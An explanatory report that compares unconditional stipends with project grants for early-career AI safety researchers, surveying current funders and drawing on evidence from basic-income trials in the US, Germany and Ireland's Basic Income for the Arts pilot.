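# Unconditional stipends versus project grants for early-career AI safety researchers

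## What is an unconditional stipend, and how are new safety researchers funded now?

AI safety researchers try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some do alignment research, studying how to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend, and how to tell whether it does. Others test models for dangerous abilities, design ways to monitor them, or work on laws and standards. Many safety researchers have jobs at AI companies, universities or government institutes. Others are independent researchers, who have no employer or university affiliation and live on grants or savings.

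"Early-career" here means new to the field, at any age. *Career development and transition funding*, a grant programme at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is open to a final-year undergraduate who wants a doctorate in machine learning, a recent physics PhD who wants six months of self-study, and a former senior engineer at an AI company who wants time to explore. The engineer gives up a large salary and the undergraduate very little. Newcomers to AI safety thus differ greatly in what economists call their outside option, the best job or income they forgo.

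An unconditional stipend is a regular payment for living costs over a fixed period, with no agreed deliverables and no limits on how the recipient spends it. A project grant pays for work that the applicant has described in advance, usually with a budget, a timetable and a final report. No trial has compared the two among safety researchers, so the evidence has to come from basic income experiments, stipends for artists, and studies of how scientists respond to different kinds of funding. How well this evidence applies to safety researchers depends partly on what their funders offer now, which is mostly neither a pure stipend nor a pure project grant.

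### Five choices inside an offer of money

Every offer of support involves five decisions. The funder chooses whether to select people by lottery, on their record, or on the merits of a plan. It decides what they promise in return, which can be nothing, forty hours a week, or a finished paper. It also sets how long the money lasts, what recipients must report along the way, and what renewal depends on, if renewal is possible. These choices can vary independently. For example, a funder could select people through a gruelling competition and then require nothing more of them, or select them by lottery and require a weekly log.

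The table compares five common kinds of support on these choices. A basic income is regular cash for everyone in some group, whatever they do. An upskilling grant pays someone to learn a field and try research in it, often for three to twelve months. A fellowship programme provides pay, a mentor, colleagues and often computing resources. A person-based award funds a researcher on their own merits, and they may then change direction. The entries describe typical cases, and real programmes vary.

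| | Selection | Promise | Length | Reporting | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Everyone in a group, or a lottery in trials | None | Open-ended, or a few years in trials | None, apart from research surveys | Automatic, or none |
| Upskilling grant | Promise and motivation | A plan of study or first projects | 3–12 months | Short updates or a final report | A new application |
| Fellowship programme | Competition, often with tests and interviews | Full-time work on a project with a mentor | 2–6 months | Frequent contact, a talk or paper | Mentor's backing and progress |
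| Person-based award | Past work | Research, on a topic the person may change | Several years | Light, with periodic review | Results over the whole period |
| Project grant | Quality of the proposal | The work in the proposal | 1–3 years | Progress against the plan | A new proposal |

An unconditional stipend pays a researcher for a fixed period without requiring them to promise any output. The definition leaves open how recipients are selected, whether they must report on their work, and whether the stipend can be renewed. This makes basic-income trials harder to use as a guide, because they usually choose recipients by lottery from a broad group. A safety funder who dropped the deliverables but kept a fierce competition for places would be copying the trials' payment terms but not their method of selection.

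In AI safety, a "stipend" is usually given for a stated purpose. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that made small grants in the field until August 2026, used the word often and nearly always in this sense. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, in the fund's report on the eleven months to March 2024, describe a six-month stipend of $40,000 to Logan Smith for building language-model tools to help alignment researchers. The fund had by then supported Smith at that rate for two years. An earlier report, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), covers a $220,000 year-long stipend to Alexander Turner for work on two named research topics.

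The Turner grant also shows that a grant's label can reveal little about the reasoning behind it. The grant was nominally for a topic, but it was close to a person-based award. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who evaluated it, disagreed quite strongly with the direction of Turner's research, but backed it because Turner kept producing better work in that direction than Habryka had expected.

The fund did give some unconditional money, in small amounts and to people it already trusted. *December 2021*, the fund's report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues on the second half of that year, lists $17,355 of "slack money" for Adam Shimi, who was already doing independent research funded by an earlier grant, and $30,000 for an anonymous researcher to free up time. A newcomer with no track record would have struggled to get either grant.

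### Where a newcomer can apply in late 2026

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious place for new safety researchers to seek funding. It made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each. Applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, according to Bergal and colleagues, and the fund raised its bar at the end of 2022 when money ran short. Counting the applications it turned down without a full review, it accepted 37.4% between January 2022 and April 2023. Zhang and colleagues report that it accepted 19.3% in the following eleven months.

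As a rule of thumb, the fund paid people roughly 70% of what they would earn in a similar industry job. Its managers wanted to spare people a huge sacrifice while discouraging those mainly after the money. Two people doing the same work could therefore receive quite different grants for living costs, depending on what each could earn in industry.

The fund closed in August 2026. EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, individuals can apply at any time and grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000. The new fund describes itself as tolerant of failure, but it supports early-stage projects and tends to prefer people who are founding something.

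BlueDot, a UK organisation that runs courses on AI safety, now makes the grants that most resemble the old upskilling grant. Its Career Transition Grants range from $20,000 to $200,000. It has made 84 so far, totalling $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each on average. Applicants need evidence of recent work or a strong equivalent, and BlueDot may interview promising ones. Recipients commit to full-time work, agree on milestones, send weekly updates, hold regular check-ins and write a short report at the end. If they take a full-time job before the grant ends, they return the unspent money.

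That is a lot of conditions for a grant meant to give someone time, but BlueDot expects plans to change and does not require applicants to know exactly how they will contribute. The milestones seem to work more as occasions to reconsider the plan than as a contract for output. BlueDot also offers smaller Rapid Grants of up to $20,000, which can cover living costs. BlueDot's *Grants* lists an application time of about 15 minutes and a total of $4.3 million over 1,359 grants. The average is just over $3,000, enough to fund weeks of someone's time or a modest project.

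Applicants to Coefficient Giving write a proposal of at most 250 words and suggest their own budget. Staff aim to answer within six weeks, and since May 2026 they have reviewed some applications jointly with BlueDot. They want a reasoned account of how the activity would lead to a useful career, but accept that the plan may fail. One recipient, Bryce Cai, planned to use the grant for introductory projects in areas such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. When Cai was offered an internship in biosecurity, Coefficient Giving supported the switch. Recipients must disclose any other income during the grant, and the funder may then change the grant's amount or length.

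The funders' directory *Funding* describes how Manifund, an online funding platform, spreads funding decisions among many "regrantors", who each control a pool of money and choose among listed projects. Regrantors can have narrow aims, as when Marius Hobbhahn set out to fund people working on scheming, which is an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. A newcomer's chance of funding therefore depends heavily on whether a regrantor is interested in their topic.

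Fellowship programmes pay more reliably but require more of researchers. MATS, a research fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London, has the largest intake. Its *Frequently asked questions* lists a stipend of $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for twelve weeks, plus travel, housing and weekday meals. Fellows work 40 hours a week on a project with a mentor. They traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their results at a closing symposium. For its winter 2027 programme, MATS announced that technical fellows can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. More than 80% of fellows who apply for an extension receive one, which lasts six to twelve months and pays $7,680 a month.

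About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 of them, between 5% and 6%, received offers, according to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*. A language model did the first screening, and mentors then ranked the applicants who reached the final stage. MATS has since raised its pay, offering $15,000 for the same twelve weeks in summer 2026. It has also moved to three cohorts a year, and applications for summer 2027 open on December 17.

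Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pays its fellows far more. They receive $3,850 a week for four months, a little over $65,000 in total, with a possible extension. Fellows must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. Anthropic staff mentor them, and they are expected to produce something public, such as a paper, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Only one of the five workstreams is AI safety as such. Applicants need to program well in Python, but they don't need a doctorate or publications.

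The MATS Residency, which appeared in August 2026, is closer to a person-based award, but it is for experienced researchers. It will support up to 30 of them a year for 6 to 24 months. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* explains that residents in the track for independent researchers first develop a plan, then have wide latitude to change direction as the work develops. Reviews take place every twelve weeks, with a larger one after a year. Applicants must still submit a research plan, two references and a sample of their work.

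The Alignment Project, by contrast, is a conventional project funder at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of applications, from a pot of £27 million. According to Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, second-round grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Grants of that size suit a laboratory with staff, so a newcomer is more likely to receive this money as a salary on somebody else's project.

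Acceptance rates are a poor way to rank these funding sources because a 15-minute form and a three-stage competition attract different people, and many applicants try several funders in turn.

### More money, and disagreement about what is scarce

Donors expect much more money to arrive. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending, with much of the early money going towards a safe transition to advanced AI. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 brings some of that wealth closer to being spendable. It is unclear how much will reach early-career researchers. For now, the sums are smaller. Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which paid evaluators recommend grants to donors, planned to distribute about $20 million in its first round, which is open to individuals. The Long-Term Future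 Fund's former managers are also overseeing the distribution of up to three quarters of its remaining balance, mainly through that round.

Funders disagree about the main bottleneck in AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, describes the bottleneck as a shortage of people who can find and vet opportunities. In *Closing the LTFF*, the outgoing lead of the Long-Term Future Fund doubts this and puts more weight on the community's ability to notice important considerations that others underrate. EA Funds thinks the field is short of organisations, since it already has plenty of courses, fellowships and upskilling grants for developing people.

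If grantmakers are short of time, stipends are attractive because they don't have to negotiate milestones or read weekly updates, although they still have to choose the recipients. If there are too few organisations, more stipends could lengthen the queue for the same few jobs. Newcomers may also face stronger competition. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier AI companies. Those who do so and apply for grants will have better records than beginners, and much larger salaries to replace.

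### What a charity can pay for

Open-ended grants are also rare because the law limits what charities can fund. In late 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund wanted to give John Wentworth, an established alignment researcher, $50,000 for six months of "general research". Bergal and colleagues explain that the managers passed the grant to a private funder because they believed such a general grant might include work a charity could not fund. They also passed on a $60,000 grant for Peter Hartree, because the public benefit of "independent study" is sometimes hard to prove.

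The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) describes Wentworth's previous grant, $35,000 for tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns whether different minds will tend to form the same high-level concepts. The fund paid that grant itself. The later grant was larger, but its lack of a specific purpose was the reason the charity did not pay it.

This was one charity being cautious about its own position, which is weaker evidence than a ruling. The managers also said at the time that they planned to make similar grants through EA Funds. By 2023 their lawyers had asked for a written justification of upskilling grants, which Bergal and colleagues published. It said that the fund's charitable purpose included encouraging qualified people to work on global catastrophic risks, and that paying them to learn served this purpose. On that reasoning, a charity needs a stated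 purpose and some reason to think the grant will serve it, but doesn't obviously need the recipient to promise a paper. A stipend "to become a safety researcher" might therefore be acceptable, although one simply "to live" would not be.

This difficulty remains. The Long-Term Future Fund's lead gave the legal complexity of unusual grants, including grants to individuals, as one reason for closing the fund in 2026. He also said he had begun to adjust what he would consider to fit the charity's constraints. The fund's successor can still make such grants, and EA Funds is working on smoother procedures. Private donors have more freedom to make them.

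### How to read a trial

MATS reports that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. MATS picked those people from a large pool because they looked promising, and some would have entered the field anyway, so the percentage alone doesn't show how much of the result is due to the programme rather than to selection.

A randomised trial solves this by choosing recipients at random. Suppose 200 applicants clear a funder's bar and there is money for 100. The funder draws lots, pays the winners and keeps in touch with the rest, who serve as a control group to show what would have happened without the money. Because the two groups differ only by chance, a large difference between them later is probably due to the support. Small trials can still mislead, since chance sometimes puts more of the stronger applicants in one group.

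Researchers often compare changes over time as well as end points. Say the paid group went from 10 hours of research a week to 30, while the control group went from 10 to 18 as its members found other ways into the field. The difference-in-differences is the first change minus the second:

(30 − 10) − (18 − 10) = 12 hours a week.

Crediting the stipend with all 20 extra hours would overstate its effect by two thirds. The same calculation can be used without a lottery, but only by assuming that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had received money. That assumption is hard to believe if the funder chose the most driven applicants.

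In labour economics, the income effect is the change in how much someone works because they have more money, with their wage unchanged. For example, a freelance programmer who earns $50 an hour might start to receive $3,000 a month. An hour of programming still pays $50, but the programmer no longer needs it to cover the rent and may cut paid work from 30 hours a week to 15. A study that counts only paid hours will record a fall, but it won't show whether the other 15 hours went into research, childcare or sleep, which is what matters to a safety funder.

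Existing safety grants do not isolate this effect. A Coefficient Giving recipient who earns money on the side may have their grant reduced, and a BlueDot recipient who takes a full-time job returns the remainder. Both rules discourage paid work by reducing what a person gains from it, which is separate from the effect of feeling richer. Someone with an unconditional stipend keeps all of it regardless of what they earn.

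## Do people work less when they get cash without conditions?

Two recent randomised trials, one American and one German, gave people unconditional cash for three years and tracked what they did. Both recruited adults aged 21 to 40 and let them keep the money whatever they earned. In the American trial, recipients did somewhat less paid work than the control group and spent most of the extra time on leisure. The German trial found almost the same difference in working hours, but its sample was so small that the result may be due to chance.

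*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2025) reports on the American trial usually called OpenResearch, after its research organisation. The trial ran in Texas and Illinois from November 2020 to October 2023. One thousand people on low incomes received $1,000 a month, and a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Their average household income before the trial was about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by roughly 40%. Some 58% of participants had a job, a fifth had a bachelor's degree, and the average household had three members. The researchers combined surveys with state employment records and diaries that participants filled in on a phone app. In the last main survey, 96% of participants still responded.

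In Germany, the non-profit Mein Grundeinkommen paid people €1,200 a month, tax-free, from spring 2021 to spring 2024. More than two million people applied. The researchers limited the trial to people who lived alone on a net income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month, and 94% of participants had paid work. Reports differ on the number of recipients. DIW Berlin, the economic research institute that announced the trial with the non-profit, gives 122 on its *Basic Income Pilot Project* page. The two main research papers cover 107 recipients and 1,580 controls, and only 99 of the 107 appear in the official employment data.

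### Hours, jobs and earnings

Recipients in the OpenResearch trial worked 1.4 hours a week less than the controls, who averaged about 30 hours, counting people without jobs as zero. Recipients were also 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job. That figure combines surveys, which show a gap of 2.2 points, with state records, which show a gap of 6.6. Most of the lost hours came from people having no job, rather than from employed people working shorter weeks. The average spell without a job lasted 7.8 months in the control group and 0.8 months longer among recipients. Partners who lived with recipients cut their hours by about as much as recipients did.

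Leaving out the payments themselves, recipients' incomes were about $1,800 a year lower than the controls'. Incomes rose in both groups during the trial, so recipients were mostly missing out on growth. To express the loss per dollar given, Vivalt and colleagues divide it by the extra money that recipients got, which was $950 a month because the controls also received $50:

$1,800 ÷ ($950 × 12) = $1,800 ÷ $11,400 ≈ 16 cents.

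Not counting the transfers, household income fell by about $3,300 a year, or 29 cents for each dollar received. Households therefore ended up about 71 cents better off per dollar and took the rest as time away from work. The effect on work grew during the three years but shrank towards the end, when recipients also looked for jobs more actively than the control group.

In *Basic income and labor supply*, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) found almost no difference in employment in Germany. In official records, the employment rate was 0.3 percentage points lower among recipients than among controls. There are signs that recipients moved towards shorter hours, as their share in full-time work was 5 points lower and their share in part-time work 3 points higher. In surveys, both groups reported working more hours over the course of the trial, but the increase was 1.3 hours a week smaller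 for recipients.

These German figures are all imprecise because each recipient makes up about one percentage point of the group. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. It runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 5 for employment, and from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 9 for part-time work. The table compares the two trials, with confidence intervals in brackets, calculated from the published standard errors.

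| | OpenResearch trial | German trial |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients / controls | 1,000 / 2,000 | 107 / 1,580 |
| Employed at the start | 58% | 94% |
| Rise in income from the payment | About 40% (household) | 46% to 110% |
| Weekly hours of work | −1.4 (−2.6 to −0.1) | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.6) |
| Employment, in points | −3.9 (−7.2 to −0.6) | −0.3 (−5.2 to +4.6) |
| Mental health, in standard deviations | No gain above 0.03 | +0.31 (0.16 to 0.45) |

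The German and American trials found nearly identical effects on hours worked, although newspapers tend to report that the German trial shows basic income does not make people lazy and that the American one shows it does. The German earnings figures also suggest that recipients worked less. Employers spent €145 a month less on recipients than on controls, counting taxes and social contributions, which is 12 cents per euro of basic income. The interval runs from a loss of 30 cents to a gain of 6 cents.

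### Where the time went

Leisure grew more than any other use of time in the OpenResearch trial's diaries, with smaller increases in travel and a mixed group of other activities. Vivalt and colleagues found no meaningful change in childcare, exercise, job search or self-improvement, and could rule out even small effects.

The researchers also found no overall improvement in recipients' job quality across 35 measures, including pay, stability, training and treatment by managers. Hourly wages were 11 cents lower among recipients who worked, and the data rule out a rise of more than 60 cents. Recipients were somewhat more likely than controls to say they would only take a job with interesting or meaningful work, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

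In Germany, recipients applied for fewer jobs than the control group, about one every six months compared with one and a half, and were slightly more likely to stay with the same employer. Bernhard and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a guaranteed income makes it less risky to leave a well-paid job for a more pleasant one.

The evidence that recipients studied more is weak in both countries. In the US, recipients in their twenties may have studied more, but older recipients if anything studied less, and the overall effect was close to zero. In Germany, the share in training or education was 2.6 percentage points higher among recipients, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.9. Economists whom the OpenResearch team asked for forecasts had expected enrolment in college courses to rise by 2.5 to 4.4 points, but the estimate for the final year was 0.2. Their forecasts of the fall in work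 were fairly accurate on average, so they seem to have understood the income effect but overestimated how many people would use the money to study.

### Wellbeing that faded, and wellbeing that lasted

In the first year, American recipients reported more satisfaction with their lives and a better balance of positive to negative feelings than the controls. By the second year these gains were small enough that they could be chance, and by the end the estimates were slightly below zero. Vivalt and colleagues point out that a one-year study would have led them to a very different conclusion. Stipends and upskilling grants in AI safety mostly last a year or less, so a survey of grantees at the end of a grant would usually fall within the period when the American recipients were still happier.

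The German gains lasted. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025, updated March 2026) measured mental health with standard questionnaires on depression and stress. Recipients improved by 0.31 standard deviations relative to the controls, which would move an average person ahead of about 62% of the control group if scores follow a bell curve. Their sense of purpose rose by 0.25 standard deviations, their life satisfaction by 0.43 and their sense of autonomy by 0.32. Satisfaction with work barely changed in the first eighteen months and then rose by about 0.24, although few recipients had changed employer because of the money.

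Recipients scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than the control group on a combined index of mental health and wellbeing during the trial, and still scored 0.36 higher eighteen months after the last payment. But their satisfaction with income declined during the trial and was close to the control group's afterwards. So something other than the monthly payment was keeping people well, and the researchers suggest it was habits and savings. Recipients saved more than a third of the money and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends.

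There are two reasons to be cautious about results this good. First, they are self-reported. The researchers planned to check stress levels by measuring cortisol, a stress hormone, in hair, but too few participants sent usable samples. Second, the controls knew what they had missed, which could have made them gloomier. This effect can explain only a little of the gap, because the controls declined by just 0.07 standard deviations on the combined index from their starting point, while recipients improved by 0.31.

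### Why the trials differ

The two employment estimates, −3.9 and −0.3 points, are 3.6 points apart, and the standard error of that gap is about 3 points. With samples of this size, a gap that large arises by chance quite often. The effect may really differ between the countries, but these trials can't establish that it does.

The two trials' results on wellbeing, however, differ. The OpenResearch trial rules out a gain in mental health of more than about 0.03 standard deviations over the whole period, while the lower end of the German interval is 0.16. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, so other explanations are worth considering.

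To explain why the German and American results differed, Bohmann and colleagues emphasize household type most. The Germans lived alone and could spend the whole payment as they liked. The Americans lived in households of three on average, so $1,000 a month came to about $333 per person, and much of it may have gone to family needs without changing the recipient's own life. This explanation is plausible, but household type was not randomly assigned, and the two groups differed in many other ways. It also explains the work results poorly, because incomes fell substantially more among Americans without children than among parents. If living without dependants had kept the Germans in their jobs, Americans without children should have cut back less than parents did.

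The German payment was also larger relative to income. Recipients had been taking home an average of €1,945 a month, so €1,200 raised their income by 62%. That could help explain why their wellbeing improved more. But it makes the employment results harder to explain, because a larger income effect should lead people to work less.

Prior employment is the most obvious difference between the two groups. In the German group, 94% already had jobs, so few people could use the money to put off taking one, which is part of what happened in the American trial. Higher prior income doesn't seem to prevent people from working less, since income in the American trial fell more among those who started above the poverty line. People with a bachelor's degree showed no drop in wages, which is more encouraging for a funder of researchers. These subgroup comparisons are exploratory, and the researchers warn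 against relying on them.

Bohmann and colleagues also argue that work itself is good for mental health, because it brings structure and company, and that Americans may have lost some of the benefit of the cash by leaving their jobs. This is hard to believe as a main explanation, since only about 4 in 100 recipients were out of work because of the payments. To cancel a gain of 0.3 standard deviations among the other 96, those 4 would each need to have become worse off by more than seven standard deviations.

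The remaining possible explanation is the national safety net. Germany has nearly universal health insurance and stronger protection for workers, so recipients there had fewer urgent bills and more money left over for things they chose. Results within the American trial also hint at this, since recipients in Texas, which has a thinner safety net than Illinois, cut their work by more. But Texas also had lower living costs and faster job growth, so a Texan who quit could live longer on the money and expect to find another job. I would want a trial in several countries with the same entry rules before putting much weight on this explanation.

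### Thirty American pilots

Dozens of American cities and counties have also run pilots, mostly shorter ones, with widely varying results. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) reviewed them in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* for the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank. They counted 122 pilots that began between 2017 and 2025, of which 30 used random assignment and published results on employment. On average, the payments in these 30 pilots raised employment by 0.8 percentage points, but the estimates ranged from a fall of 19 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a rise of 20 in Denver.

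Much of that spread comes from small samples. Half of the thirty pilots paid 151 people or fewer. If a pilot has 110 people in each group and half of them would have jobs anyway, the groups' employment rates could easily differ by 10 percentage points even if the money had no effect. The margin of error on that difference is about 13 points either way. A simple average also gives a pilot with 100 recipients as much weight as one with 3,000.

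The four pilots that paid at least 500 people agree more closely with one another. Employment fell by about 5 points in Compton, California, and by about 4 in both Los Angeles and the OpenResearch trial, and it hardly changed in Chelsea, Massachusetts. The average change was −3.2 points. Size is only a rough guide to quality, since the largest pilot, in Los Angeles, lost track of 55% of its participants. But leaving it out only changes the average to −3.0.

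Pilots commonly lost participants, with an average loss of 37% among the 26 for which Corinth and Mayhew could work out a figure. If people who found jobs were more likely to stop answering surveys in one group than in the other, the estimated effect on employment could be too high or too low. Some pilots also counted unpaid care at home as employment. All thirty pilots overlapped with the pandemic or its aftermath, when governments were sending out other cash and the job market was unusual. Corinth and Mayhew found no sign that payments that were larger relative to income reduced employment more, which is another reason to doubt that payment size explains much about the two main trials.

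Bernhard and colleagues, who are more favourable to basic income, read this kind of evidence differently. They see their German result as typical of a literature in which cash has little or no effect on work. They cite a 2018 review by the economist Ioana Marinescu, in which most studies found no statistically significant effect on whether people worked. They also cite a Finnish experiment that found no effect on employment, and Alaska's yearly dividend to its residents, which left employment unchanged and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. They estimate that a government paying the German basic income would lose only about 8 cents in taxes and contributions for each euro it handed out.

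Even in the larger pilots, about 96 or 97 in 100 people made the same choice about having a job as they would have made without the money, which is a fair reply to anyone who expects recipients to stop working. The evidence that cash has no effect at all is less convincing. A small study that finds no significant effect often can't rule out a 4-point fall in employment, and this is true of the German trial. The claim that cash raises employment has the least support. Mayors for a Guaranteed Income, an advocacy group, argues that cash pays for the childcare and transport people need to work, but the OpenResearch trial found no significant reduction in reported barriers of this kind.

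### Projects of their own

Both trials also measured whether people used their freedom to start something. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients became more willing to take financial risks and more likely to say that they had an idea for a business or meant to start one, but they were hardly more likely to have started one. The data are consistent with a rise of at most 2.6 percentage points, or 26 extra people per 1,000 recipients. The businesses were small, such as printing T-shirts or putting a vending machine in an apartment block.

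The effect on business activity grew over time, and in the third year it fell just short of statistical significance. In Germany, too, self-employment may have risen late in the trial, although the average effect was only 0.3 points, with an interval from −4.4 to +5.0. Perhaps three years is too short for plans to turn into businesses. If so, a six-month stipend is unlikely to show such an effect.

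When Bohmann and colleagues asked German recipients at the end of the study to describe in their own words what the money had changed, 37% mentioned their work or education. Some of them would have made those changes anyway, and the control group could not answer the same question for comparison. The measured differences in time use were small. Recipients reported spending 0.3 hours a week more on education and 0.4 hours more on volunteering than the control group, and either difference could be due to chance.

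These measures could miss the kind of work that a safety funder wants. An unpaid research project is neither a business nor a college course. Time spent on self-improvement didn't change in the American diaries, but someone who spent their evenings on such a project might have logged it as solitary leisure or "other" instead. Averages could also hide a few recipients who did much more of this work. If 2 in 100 recipients each put an extra 20 hours a week into a project, the group average would rise by only 0.4 hours, which is less than the German trial's margin of error for time spent on education (more than an hour either way).

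Neither trial specifically recruited people who had work of their own but too little time for it. Most artists are in that position, and Irish artists on a basic income spent more hours on their art. Economists would expect this of people who value one kind of work for its own sake and do other jobs to pay the bills.

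## What did a basic income do for artists in Ireland?

From August 2022 to February 2026, the Irish government paid 2,000 artists and arts workers €325 a week and did not ask them to produce anything in return. The pilot, called Basic Income for the Arts, was a response to the pandemic, which had shut down the arts sector and driven some artists into other jobs. The government wanted to know whether a steady income would let artists concentrate on creative work and stay in the field. It chose recipients by lottery and followed a control group.

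### Who got the money, and on what terms

More than 9,000 people applied in spring 2022, and officials found 8,206 of them eligible. *Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)* (Feldkircher and O'Donnell, 2024), an evaluation of the pilot for the arts ministry, reports that applicants needed two pieces of evidence that they were active in the arts. They could use membership of a professional body, income from art, a press review or two rejected grant applications. A separate stream took people who had trained within the previous five years. Officials then drew 2,000 people at random for the payment and 1,000 for the control group. The recipients were therefore practising artists, but they had not been chosen as the most promising.

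The payment was €16,900 a year. It was taxable and counted as income for welfare purposes, so people on benefits gained less from it. Recipients lost their place if they moved abroad, began full-time study, fell behind on their taxes or missed two surveys in a row.

The control group received €650 a year for completing two surveys, each with more than 80 questions. After a year, 99% of recipients and 97% of controls were still taking part, whereas the American pilots that Corinth and Mayhew reviewed lost 37% of participants on average. *What happens when you give artists free money?* (Sanders and Piggott, 2026) partly attributes the high retention to the survey payments, which were about ten times what similar studies offer.

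### More time on art

The researchers surveyed both groups every six months. Feldkircher and O Donnell's *Basic Income for the Arts* (2025) extended the evaluation to two years, and Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025) summarises the results. The table shows how much more recipients changed than controls since October 2022. The six-month figures are differences between the published averages.

| Outcome | Six months | One year | Two years |
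|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours on own creative practice | About +4 | +7.8 | +11 |
| Weekly hours of paid work outside the arts | −3.3 | −2.7 | More than −3 |
| Finished any new work in the past six months, in points | +7.3 | +7.7 | +14 |
| Number of new works in the past six months | +5.2 | +3.6 | +3.9 |
| Monthly spending on practice | +€430 | +€553 | +€250 |
| Life satisfaction, on a scale of 1 to 10 | +0.7 | +0.7 | About +1 |
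| Felt depressed or downhearted in the past four weeks, in points | −9.8 | −6.1 | −15 |
| Felt anxious in the past four weeks, in points | −9.7 | −8.2 | −16 |

After a year, the extra creative time consisted of 3.8 hours a week making work, 2.2 on research and experimentation, 1.1 on administration and 0.7 on training. Recipients took only about an hour more leisure a week, whereas those in the American OpenResearch trial spent most of the time they freed from work on leisure.

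The payment works out to about €30 for each of the 11 extra hours of creative practice. For comparison, an industry survey that Feldkircher and O’Donnell cite found median earnings of €17.31 an hour in the performing arts in 2022. The payment also reduced hardship, so it would be unfair to count all of it as the cost of the extra hours.

Much of the measured effect comes from the control group spending less time making work. Recipients spent 21.3 hours a week on it at the first survey, 23.9 a year later and nearly 24 the year after that, while the controls went from 21.6 to 20.4 and then to 19. The gap widened in the second year because the controls cut back while the recipients held steady. Preventing a decline is as much a benefit as producing a rise, but the result then depends heavily on the controls being a fair comparison.

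It is also unclear where all the extra hours came from. Less paid work outside the arts accounts for only about a third of them, and the evaluators found no significant change in sleep, housework, care or exercise. The average hours in the survey's fifteen categories of time use add up to 138 a week for recipients in October 2022 and 145 a year later, while the controls' total fell from 143 to 141. A week has 168 hours, so recipients may have drawn on time that the survey did not cover, such as commuting. But their total rose by about 8 hours relative to the controls', as much as the entire increase in creative time, and some of that rise may be due to recipients reporting their hours more generously.

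Recipients also finished more work. After a year, 79% of them had completed something new in the previous six months, compared with 69% of the controls. The estimate of 3.6 extra works is less certain, because it passes only the loosest of the evaluators' three tests of statistical significance. Recipients reported 8.2 works at the start, 13.5 after six months and 9.9 after a year. The count combines songs, novels and films, so such swings are unsurprising.

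In the first year, recipients' extra spending on their practice equalled 39% of the payment and went mostly on equipment and materials. By the second year this had fallen to about 18%. gov.ie's *Basic Income for the Arts*, the ministry's announcement of the two-year results, reports that the payment made no difference to recipients' unpaid arts work, commission prices, artist residencies or applications for arts funding. About 30% of recipients had applied for a grant in the six months before October 2023, down from 34% a year earlier, and the share in the control group fell similarly, from 39% to 36%. This suggests that artists treated the basic income as an addition to project grants.

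### Staying in the arts

In October 2022, 6% of the control group had not worked in the arts in the previous six months. Creatives Unite reports that this share had risen to 13.5% two years later, while among recipients it stayed between 4% and 5.5%. After adjusting for the small initial difference between the groups, recipients were 6 percentage points more likely than controls to have worked in the arts.

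This is encouraging evidence on persistence, but the effect is small for the money spent. In the control group, 86.5% also kept working in the arts. Two years of payments cost €33,800 per recipient. If 6 in 100 recipients stayed active because of the money, the government paid about €560,000 for each additional artist still working at that point. Retention was only one of the pilot's aims, so this is not a fair measure of its overall value, but it does show that keeping people in a field is expensive when most would have stayed anyway.

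The measure is also loose. Someone who did a week's work in the arts in six months counts the same as someone who worked throughout. It leaves out people who moved abroad or went back to full-time study, since they had to leave the pilot, although few participants left in the first year. The two-year figures cover a period when recipients were still being paid, so they can't show who would stay in the arts once the money stopped.

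Other survey answers help explain how the payment kept people working. After a year, 48% of recipients and 66% of controls said that at least once in the previous six months they had wanted to work in the arts but been unable to. By October 2024, 17% of recipients blamed low pay for this, about half the share among controls. Feldkircher and O'Donnell suggest that the money may have let artists turn down badly paid jobs, or accept them when they cared about the work. In the second case, part of the benefit goes to those who hire artists at low pay.

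### Anxiety, depression and poverty

Recipients' average life satisfaction rose from 6.2 to 6.8 out of 10 in the first year, while the control group's stayed at 6.1. After two years the averages were about 7 for recipients and 6 for controls, according to The Journal of Music's *Ireland publishes latest report on Basic Income for the Arts Pilot*. The share of recipients who had felt depressed or downhearted in the previous four weeks fell from 68% to 59% in six months, rose to 62% by the end of the year and then fell to 54%. Among controls it stayed close to 75%. Participants could only answer yes or no, so a yes could mean a brief low mood or a serious illness.

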